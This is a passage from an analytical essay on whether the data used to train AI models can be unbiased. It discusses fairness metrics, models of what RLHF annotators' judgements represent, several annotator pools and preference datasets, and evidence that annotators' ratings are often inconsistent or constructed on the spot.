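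The example shows that a failed metric is not in itself unfairness. It is less useful for judging whether data are biased, because it stipulates that every label is correct and that everyone can see how the coins land. A reply on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that the criteria he rejects may be necessary for some of them. Hedden agrees that race, unlike room membership, influences people's circumstances and behaviour, but replies that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness in general.

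It is also easy to discriminate with a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose 20% of borrowers in a mostly Black neighbourhood default, and a bank gives everyone there a risk score of 20%. If Black and white residents default at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race. But half of the residents might have a risk of 5% and the other half 35%, and a bank that ignores income and credit history will refuse them all. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't even necessary for fairness, because we don't think ordinary hiring is unfairly biased when it lacks calibration. Hedden, who defends calibration, says it is probably not sufficient. So even the most defensible of these metrics can't certify that an algorithm is fair, let alone that the data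 behind it are unbiased.

Like the metrics, Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach depends on the choice of target. They write that developers must carefully define and measure what they are predicting, or they will entrench biases in the data. They also accept that a single threshold isn't always best. For example, a college might use different standards for different groups because a diverse student body benefits everyone.

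### Metrics as warnings

Fairness metrics can still serve a more modest purpose, as diagnostics, despite all of these objections. Yeom and Tschantz argue that when a model fails a metric, developers should investigate whether the cause is a faulty algorithm, missing information or a mismatch between the label and the construct. Adjusting the model until it passes would leave the cause in place. Hedden also allows that a failure may be some evidence of unfairness, but adds that the unfairness may lie in society or in how people use the predictions.

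A disparity can be worth correcting even when the data accurately record people's choices. Weerts and colleagues describe a Dutch dating app, Breeze, whose developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The developers worried that this would count as preferential treatment. The institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to act. The app's data may have accurately recorded whom its users liked, but the institute applied a legal standard for how the app should treat people.

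The labels in preference datasets for language models are also people's choices: annotators pick between two answers. A reward model that predicted every choice correctly would therefore pass any bias-preserving metric, whether the annotators had picked the more accurate answer, the more flattering one, or the one written in the dialect closest to their own.

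## What are annotators' judgements supposed to stand for?

A man asks an AI model to write an email telling his manager exactly what he thinks of her. The model writes two drafts. One is scathing, and the other is firm but polite and ends with a suggestion to wait a day before sending anything. Which draft an annotator should pick as better depends on what the choice is supposed to measure.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system could align with. They can favour different drafts.

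| Goal | What the model does | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the man tells it to do | The scathing one |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by the request | The polite one, if he wants his manager to treat him better |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | The scathing one, if he usually sends blunt emails |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | The polite one, if his manager is about to decide on his promotion and he doesn't know it |
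| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Perhaps neither, if any complaint would cost him his job |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | It depends on what they think he owes his manager |

Gabriel finds a problem with each goal. Following instructions literally can be disastrous, as when King Midas was ruined by getting his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. People's behaviour can reflect addiction, or low expectations after a life of deprivation. To use informed preferences, somebody has to correct people's actual choices, and even a fully informed person may want to hurt others. Interests avoid some of these problems, but stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel favours values, which leaves the question of whose values to use.

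The six goals are different constructs, so the same data can measure one well and another badly. If annotators follow requests to the letter, their choices will measure instructions well but interests poorly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers rely heavily on preferences in practice, despite an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. For example, people click on many links that do them no good.

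### Three roles for annotators

Even after choosing one of Gabriel's goals, a developer needs a reason to consider a particular annotator's opinion. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) identifies three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. They try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

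On the evidence model, an annotator's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, which may be about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. An annotator can provide evidence of those views either by being good at judging what other people think or by being part of a representative sample of the community.

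On the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if there is no correct answer for the annotators to find. He thinks a group can have this right but a lone annotator can't. The group has to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer probably has to consent to its authority.

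One objection is that annotators answer to the company that hires them and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and delegate power to them. This shows the arrangement is possible, but a law usually protects such agencies' independence. None of the annotation projects described below reports comparable protection.

Each model affects how a developer should collect the data. Coyne's recommendations differ between the two kinds of evidence, so there are four columns.

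| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which reply best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this reply true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
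| How to validate the answers | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with one another | Compare them with one another | Use neither comparison | Use neither comparison |
| How to combine them | A majority verdict is usually enough | A majority verdict is usually enough | Keep the share on each side | Majority rule is a starting point, but the choice needs a moral argument |

The third row differs because agreement among annotators is a good sign only if there is one answer to find. If the public is divided over a joke, a sample that represents the public should be divided too.

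The usual mathematics of reward models, as Liu and colleagues describe it, treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of a single unobserved reward. This is more natural for annotators who are all trying to reproduce the designers' opinion or find a fact than for annotators who represent people who want different things.

### One screening test, different results

Suppose a company recruits 100 people whose views mirror the public's and asks them whether its model should tell a joke about religion if a user asks for one. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. The company's researchers would all say no. The company then tests the recruits on other questions and dismisses those who often disagree with the researchers. This removes 45 of the people who said yes and five of those who said no. Of the 50 who remain, 15 say yes, so the share saying yes has fallen from 60% to 30%.

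| What the answers should stand for | Correct share saying yes | Error before screening | Error after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' judgement | 0% | +60 points | +30 points |
| The public's views | 60% | 0 | −30 points |
| A moral fact that the model should refuse | 0% | +60 points | +30 points |
| A moral fact that the model should tell the joke | 100% | −40 points | −70 points |

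On the extension model, screening halves the bias. If the company uses the majority answer, screening removes the error altogether, because the majority now gives the researchers' answer. But if the annotators' answers are evidence of the public's views, screening creates a bias that wasn't there before.

On the authority model, the dismissals are even harder to defend. The public's representatives voted 60–40 to allow the joke, and the company replaced them with a group that voted 35–15 against allowing it. A vote is a decision rather than an estimate, so strictly it has no statistical bias. But the pool's authority depended on its being representative, and as an estimate of how the public would vote, the new result understates support for allowing the joke by 30 points.

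If the answers are evidence of a moral fact, screening helps if the researchers are right and otherwise hurts. The recruits' answers are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the researchers are right.

### Three early annotator pools

OpenAI used a similar screening test for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers compared the results with their own and chose the team partly by subjective judgement, with a "soft" cutoff of 75% agreement.

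Coyne classifies this as extension and quotes Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The statement is accurate but incomplete, because it comes from a list that also includes the preferences of the labellers and of the customers who supplied the prompts. They add that these customers weren't representative of everyone who uses language models or is affected by them. Even after screening, the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so they can't all have been reproducing a single view.

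What the labels were meant to measure also changed during the project. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same label could therefore be correct under the first instructions and wrong under the second.

Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The researchers chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and didn't filter them by agreement. The workers' choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is a poor result if the workers' judgements are supposed to extend the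 researchers' own, but not necessarily if they are supposed to be evidence, because the workers might have noticed things that the researchers missed.

Coyne treats this project as an example of the evidence model, since Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The crowd was small, with about 20 people having produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection. These annotators were also unreliable about some facts, often preferring replies with web links that didn't work, although the researchers' instructions stated that lying isn't helpful. Anybody could have detected this bias by clicking on the links.

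PRISM, an academic dataset, came closer to a sample of the public. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The participants talked to 21 models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and rated the replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. Samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. Quotas elsewhere kept a few countries from dominating their regions. All the participants spoke English, and as a group they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

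Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of people matters by letting groups of participants choose a favourite model and measuring how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others rated poorly, and a group drawn only from men tended to serve other people worse. But a group of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the US sample on average than a representative group of 100 Americans, while leaving non-white participants worse off. A developer who wanted the highest average rating might therefore prefer the less representative group, though one who thought of annotators as representatives would have reason to object.

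PRISM could be evidence of community views, but it doesn't meet Coyne's conditions for authority, because no developer agreed to follow the participants' ratings. Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, say that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

### Who supplies the data now

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. They also made a subset for each country balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and these subsets include 2,215 people in total. They avoid calling the subsets representative because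 their separate survey of 15,000 people, recruited by the polling company YouGov, also matched education and region.

Other researchers have been less careful. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 15,000 survey respondents as the dataset's participants. It also reports that many preference judgements still come from very small pools of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. *PALMs* (2026) uses Community Alignment to train a separate model for each of the five countries and calls the results "Population Aligned Language Models". This treats paid annotators' judgements as evidence of their countries' views, which requires a stronger claim about the sample than Zhang and colleagues make.

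Zhang and colleagues also found that the replies annotators choose from often leave out some values, which better sampling of annotators can't fix. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some annotators might prefer a reply that offers comfort from her faith, but they can't choose it if all the replies are secular. For a set of everyday requests, four ordinary replies from the same model included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised this to 60%. The problem is especially serious for the authority model, because annotators have limited power if they can only choose among replies they didn't write.

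The French government collects preferences from volunteers through a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). By February 2026 the site had recorded more than 250,000 votes. Visitors don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part but leaves little information for reweighting the votes. Schools and universities use the site a lot, and Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects its rankings of models. They also think companies probably hold large amounts of similar data that outsiders generally can't use.

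The votes are better seen as evidence of what the site's visitors like. The voters weren't a random sample of France, and government sponsorship doesn't make them its representatives. The site's ranking is also mainly for exploration and education.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from a better sample but doesn't ask anybody to compare replies. It uses 100 people from each of 20 countries in a large international survey of values with nationally representative samples. A language model reads each person's answers about topics such as family and work, then writes scenarios, each with one reply that the person would supposedly prefer and one that they wouldn't. This produces about 500,000 examples, but their labels are guesses about how opinions in a survey would carry over to conversations with an AI.

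To test models trained on these data, Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The evaluators judged the trained models' replies more typical than the comparison models' replies. Agarwal and colleagues chose this question because a representative panel is hard to recruit for a small study. Evaluators' own preferences matter less when they are reporting their country's views. But if most people in a country overestimate how traditional their neighbours are, the evaluators probably will too.

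### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. They could accept most of Coyne's framework and still object to the idea that someone has to choose a target. If it is a fact that the model should refuse to tell the joke, annotators' answers are biased when they systematically depart from that fact, whether or not anyone chose it as the target. This would support the absolute reading of "unbiased".

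Gabriel replies that in practice developers would have to align AI with "some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself". That is true, but a realist could say the same about astronomy. A model learns about the planets from what people have written, but we still want what they wrote to be true.

It is harder to say how anyone could discover that annotators were biased relative to the moral facts. Ordinary facts can often be checked separately. Researchers in the hospital study could compare patients' costs with their illnesses, and anyone can test a link by clicking on it.

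How well agreement among annotators checks their moral judgements depends on how reliable each annotator is. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each voter judges independently and is more likely than not to be right. With 101 independent annotators, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

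The votes can't show which of these situations we are in. If q is the chance that an annotator says yes, the probability that k out of n annotators say yes is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,q^k\,(1-q)^{n-k}$$

When 60% of a very large group say yes, q must be close to 0.6. This could be because yes is the right answer and annotators are right 60% of the time, or because no is the right answer and they are right 40% of the time. Both explanations give the same probabilities for every result, however many annotators take part.

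A realist could decide which annotators to trust by testing them on clear cases. Someone who thinks it is fine to torture people for fun is probably a poor guide to harder questions. Another method is to look for inconsistency. If annotators approve of a joke about one religion and condemn the same joke about another, some of their answers are presumably wrong, even if we can't tell which. But both methods rely on moral judgements that the tester already trusts, namely that torture for fun is wrong and that the two jokes are morally alike.

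Checking annotators' moral judgements requires a moral theory, just as scientists rely on physical theory to check their clocks. But a bad physical theory eventually makes predictions that anyone can see are false, and moral theories make few such predictions. If the people who design the test share the annotators' moral mistakes, the test won't detect them.

The realist may be right that data can be biased relative to a target nobody chose, since a bias can exist without anyone being able to detect it. But a developer who wants to show that data are free of such bias still has to trust somebody's moral judgement. There would also be more than one moral fact to ask about, since what would be best for the man with the angry email is a different question from what he owes his manager.

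Gabriel also objects that any moral theory we can now point to is very unlikely to capture the whole truth. Even if we found the true one, he argues, reasonable people would still disagree, so building it into AI would impose it on people who reject it. This second objection is about legitimacy, and a realist can accept it and still believe there are moral facts. For example, a representative group might have the right to decide how a model treats religious jokes and still make the wrong decision.

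### Mixing the models

Coyne thinks many projects combine the three models in ways that don't work. Authority and extension are incompatible, because selecting, training and overruling annotators so that they match the designers destroys their independence. Evidence and authority fit together better. For example, we have reason to respect a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be correct and because the jurors were chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's views.

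He describes three failures that can result:

- Self-defeat happens when parts of a project work against each other, as when a company wants to learn the community's standards but dismisses people who disagree with its staff.
- Fragmentation happens when vague instructions lead some annotators to apply company policy and others their own standards.
- Misattribution happens when a company says that experts or the public made the decisions while it kept much of the control itself.

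Misattribution seems the most serious, because it can make the company look less responsible for harm than it is.

Some of Coyne's examples are weaker than his general argument. He thinks InstructGPT defeats itself because candidate annotators had to say which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which suggests that their judgements were treated as evidence rather than extension. But the researchers may simply have wanted to know what would offend groups they didn't belong to, which is the kind of combination he allows. He also says that Anthropic diluted its workers' judgements by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, a messaging service. But Bai and colleagues say the channel was meant to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems.

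His example of fragmentation is more convincing. Labellers for InstructGPT had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Their instructions defined each term, but a labeller checking for "not denigrating members of certain groups" still wouldn't know whose idea of denigration to use. Coyne suggests that such gaps may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though he leaves the effect of instructions for future research.

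### Separate data for separate qualities

Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a suitable model for each. A company could use extension for tone, deciding for itself whether its assistant sounds cheerful or formal. It could ask knowledgeable people about drug doses and a sample of the community about offensive words. For political controversies, such as whether the assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, he recommends giving a representative group the authority to decide.

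There is some evidence that splitting helps. In an experiment in *Safe RLHF* (2023), workers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This suggests that the overall question had let people weigh the two qualities differently. But on Coyne's own account, more agreement is an improvement only if the annotators are tracking a single standard. If the safety labels were meant to represent a divided public, more agreement could be a bad sign.

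Following this advice is expensive, because every additional quality needs its own annotators and instructions, and at some point the expense will outweigh the benefit. The qualities are also hard to separate. For example, whether a frank reply about an illness is harmful may depend on whether it is true. People who disagree about ethics will also disagree about which model to use. Someone who thinks offensiveness is an objective matter would want good judges of it, whereas Coyne would ask a sample of the community. A critic could also say that the assistant in the election example should just state who won, since that is a matter of fact.

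Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves open how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. He replies that every method of producing a single reward weighs them, even if only implicitly, and that developers can ask whether extension, evidence or authority should settle the weights. That is fair, but someone still has to choose among the three. In InstructGPT's final evaluations, the researchers set the weights themselves, telling labellers to prefer a much more helpful output even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the stakes weren't high.

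## Do annotators' answers measure preferences at all?

One PRISM annotator typed "Hello" to a model, which answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same exchange came up three times, and the annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Extension, evidence and authority all depend on an annotator's answer expressing some kind of judgement, and it is hard to say what judgement these three ratings could express.

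*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to argue that researchers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on three findings from survey research and psychology.

### Three findings about answers

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, the answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many people apparently had no opinion on those issues but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a lot.

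Other answers express a preference that didn't exist before the question. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. People form a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the way of asking affects the result. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher on a scale. A treatment with a 90% survival rate also has a 10% mortality rate, but the two descriptions lead people to different choices.

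The third finding concerns measurement invariance, which holds when a question measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. When three annotators judge a reply to a man whose dog has died, one might take "helpful" to mean informative, another might take it to mean comforting, and the third might want the reply to suggest something the man can do. They could disagree about whether the reply is helpful even if they agree about how informative, comforting and practical it is.

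Researchers can detect many non-attitudes by asking a question twice, because people without a view often change their answer. Rewording the question can reveal constructed preferences, because different words bring different considerations to mind. Neither check detects a failure of invariance, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently even if other annotators take it to mean something else. To detect this, researchers have to interview annotators about how they understand the question, or look for questions that different groups answer differently even when they agree on related ones.

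Annotators can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. But their agreement with one another about similarity in meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They may have had different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant, though their consistency alone can't confirm this.

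### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, from 0 for a question about the weather in Seattle to 100 for one about trafficking children. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

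These figures are hard to interpret because the items in a pair were similar but not always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the person had rated two different replies, which may well have deserved different ratings. The PRISM figure also depends on which pairs they count. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs and found 54.9% inconsistent. That larger pool may include the replies from up to four models that Kirk and colleagues showed participants after each opening prompt. If so, the 54.9% partly measures whether people liked some models' replies more than others.

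The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the two prompts in four of those pairs should get different ratings. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Annotators rated the second prompt 23 points higher on average, which seems sensible. Li and colleagues designed the dataset to contain such contrasts. For each of 5,692 prompts, a language model wrote eleven versions ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same prompt.

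Ghafouri and colleagues found 78 inconsistent pairs of ratings (11.6%) with a stricter test. They counted differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between prompts that weren't equivalent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

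That annotator's ratings are hard to defend, but deciding which prompts are equivalent also takes judgement, and a single researcher did it. Annotators as a whole rated the first reactor prompt 80 and the second 65, so some of them may have read the second as a more ordinary engineering question.

### The 44 identical cases

The cleanest comparison uses the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM with the same prompt, reply and model. Their ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified each case.

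| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting with ratings of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, with ratings of 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, with ratings of 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with the user's opinion of people who lead insurrections, with ratings of 63 and 85 |

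The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so its rating might depend on which of these the person had in mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified only 44 cases and picked them for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classes also depend on the reader's opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that the classes are meaningful, but their method made this result very likely. Only four cases involved contested values, and they classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine.

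Some of the differences may have other explanations. The matching covered the prompt and reply but not the earlier conversation, and someone who says "Hello" again because the last answer was useless might reasonably dislike a cheerful greeting. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model together, so they may have rated some identical replies side by side instead of on separate occasions. Participants also used a slider that didn't display numbers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise. The slider alone probably wouldn't produce a gap of 90 points, but it could contribute to the smaller ones.

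### Consistency and harm ratings

To find out whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

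Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points, although they describe the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes.

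Li and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, which decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Their summary says that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but in an appendix they give the number as 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only the *less* consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The two counts add up to 28, or about 18.7% of the prompts, so the 18.6% figure may combine them. Any filter would probably flip some verdicts, because they deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

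More fundamentally, the ratio can penalise careful annotators. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to graphic, and an annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If her ratings of random prompts vary by the same amount, her ratio is 1. Another annotator finds the whole topic upsetting and rates all five prompts 85, so his ratio is zero. By this measure his preferences are more stable, although she may have read the prompts more closely. People who judge by topic might also tend to give higher ratings, which could explain part of the 13-point difference.

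### Does filtering remove bias or change the target?

Even with a perfect measure of consistency, it wouldn't be obvious that a company should remove inconsistent annotators. Suppose 50 of its 100 annotators have settled views about a prompt, and 40 of those call it harmful. The other 50 have no settled view, and 20 of them call it harmful. Removing the annotators without settled views would raise the share who call the prompt harmful from 60% to 80%.

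| What the company wants to know | Correct share | Error before filtering | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| How all the annotators answer this question | 60% | 0 | +20 points |
| What those with settled views think | 80% | −20 points | 0 |
| What everyone would think after reflection, if the unsettled then divided like the settled | 80% | −20 points | 0 |
| What everyone would think after reflection, if the unsettled then split evenly | 65% | −5 points | +15 points |

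Filtering out answers from people without settled opinions removes bias if the goal is to measure settled opinions, but creates bias if the goal is to measure how everyone answers. If the goal is to measure the opinions people would hold after thinking a question over, the effect depends on what the excluded people would decide, which nobody can learn from the remaining answers.

Filtering is also a form of selection, so by Meng's formula the error depends on the correlation between staying in the data and giving a certain answer. In PluriHarms, annotators' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistent annotators distort the verdicts. If the target is everybody's view, it is equally good evidence that removing those annotators would distort the verdicts.

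A company might not notice this distortion, because age, race, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. A sample that matched the population's demographics before filtering would probably still match them afterwards, even though its average opinion had changed.

People who fail a consistency test may also be the ones who think hardest about the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as the number of dependent children and years on the waiting list, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. The 404 people they analysed had passed every attention check, but on average still changed their answers to repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time.

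Participants were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult and when they considered more features. Those who spent longer on their answers were also slightly less consistent. A consistency filter would therefore keep someone who always favours the patient with more children and so rarely changes their answer, but it might remove someone who weighs all eight features and sometimes answers inconsistently.

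Keswani and colleagues also ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person's answers change. The later answer may be better if the person reconsidered after seeing more cases, but it may be worse if they were getting tired. It's impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

Researchers sometimes filter answers instead of people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" judgements were too inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" judgements. This makes the test more reliable, but a high score shows only that a model can predict clear preferences.

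### Does the noise average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the reply that inconsistency averages out over enough annotators. For pure non-attitudes this is partly right. If a share u of annotators choose at random, and the others prefer reply a to reply b with probability p, the overall probability of choosing a is

$$P = (1-u)\,p + \frac{u}{2}$$

When the true reward scores are three points apart, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a p of about 0.95. If 40% of annotators choose at random, P falls to 0.77, and the fitted scores will be only about 1.2 points apart however many annotators take part. Reply a still has the higher score, so the random answers do no harm if the developer only wants to know which reply is better, but they distort the comparison if the developer has to weigh this gap against a difference in another quality, such as safety.

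*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how label errors affect reward models by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected replies in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average gap between the scores a model gave the two replies halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. A person who chooses at random picks the wrong reply half the time, so these error rates are roughly what would result if a third or two-thirds of annotators chose at random. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Errors did far more damage when Wu concentrated them in pairs where the two replies were close.

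The errors were artificial, so Wu's results don't show how much damage real inconsistency does. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this either, and call it an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Constructed preferences are less likely to average out, because annotators usually see the same wording. If an alarming technical term makes most people judge a request more harshly, adding annotators only makes the harsher average more precise.

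Another reply is that better statistical models could handle these problems, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that such a model would still fail to separate uninformative answers from those that are informative once we know the question's wording. A model could probably learn the difference from enough repeated and reworded questions. But to correct for the wording, its developer would have to decide which wording gives the right answer.

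Inattention probably explains the rating of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, as it did in the kidney study, so companies can't eliminate it just by dismissing careless annotators.

### Evidence of real preferences

Wu also tested whether annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of replies and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person rejected a reply that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when it was shown as their choice.

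This is weaker evidence against preference data than it may seem. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the replies, and the platform records the original choice. People who miss a swap could still have had a reason for their original choice, even if they remember it badly or are too trusting to question the page.

There is also evidence that ratings contain real preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Wu's experiment suggests some caution, since people may readily endorse whatever is presented as their own opinion.

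A blind comparison of four models is more convincing. The starting model gave the favourite opening reply in 22.0% of trials. Training it on everyone's PRISM ratings raised this to 28.5%, and a version that also learned each participant's own preferences reached 31.8%. Ratings that were pure noise wouldn't have produced this improvement. But the trained models also wrote longer replies, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by about 1.6. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank considerably. The trained models were also more flattering, which participants rewarded. So the ratings measured something people still liked two years later, although it may not be what developers mean by helpfulness.

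### The way of asking

If people construct some preferences only when asked, there may be no answer independent of the question. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Neither method is obviously the biased one. If 80% of patients accepted an operation when they heard its survival rate and 50% when they heard its mortality rate, nobody could say which figure was the true level of support. A company could get an unbiased estimate of either figure, but it would have to define its target to include how the question was asked.

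Some ways of asking may still produce better judgements than others. In *RLHS* (2026), evaluators saw simulated consequences of a model's advice before giving feedback. This aligned models better than ordinary RLHF in tests on marketplace interactions, restaurant recommendations and online course advising. This method is a reasonable choice if the target is what people would prefer once they know the outcome.

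Ghafouri and colleagues recommend some cheaper improvements. Repeating 5% of the items would identify the least reliable annotators and add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They also suggest letting people answer "unsure". Unlike filtering, this lets annotators say for themselves that they have no view. In the earlier example, the company might then report 40 people who call the prompt harmful, 10 who don't and 50 who are unsure. It would still have to decide how to treat the 50, but anyone using the data could see that it had made that decision.

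## What does a pooled preference dataset estimate when people disagree?

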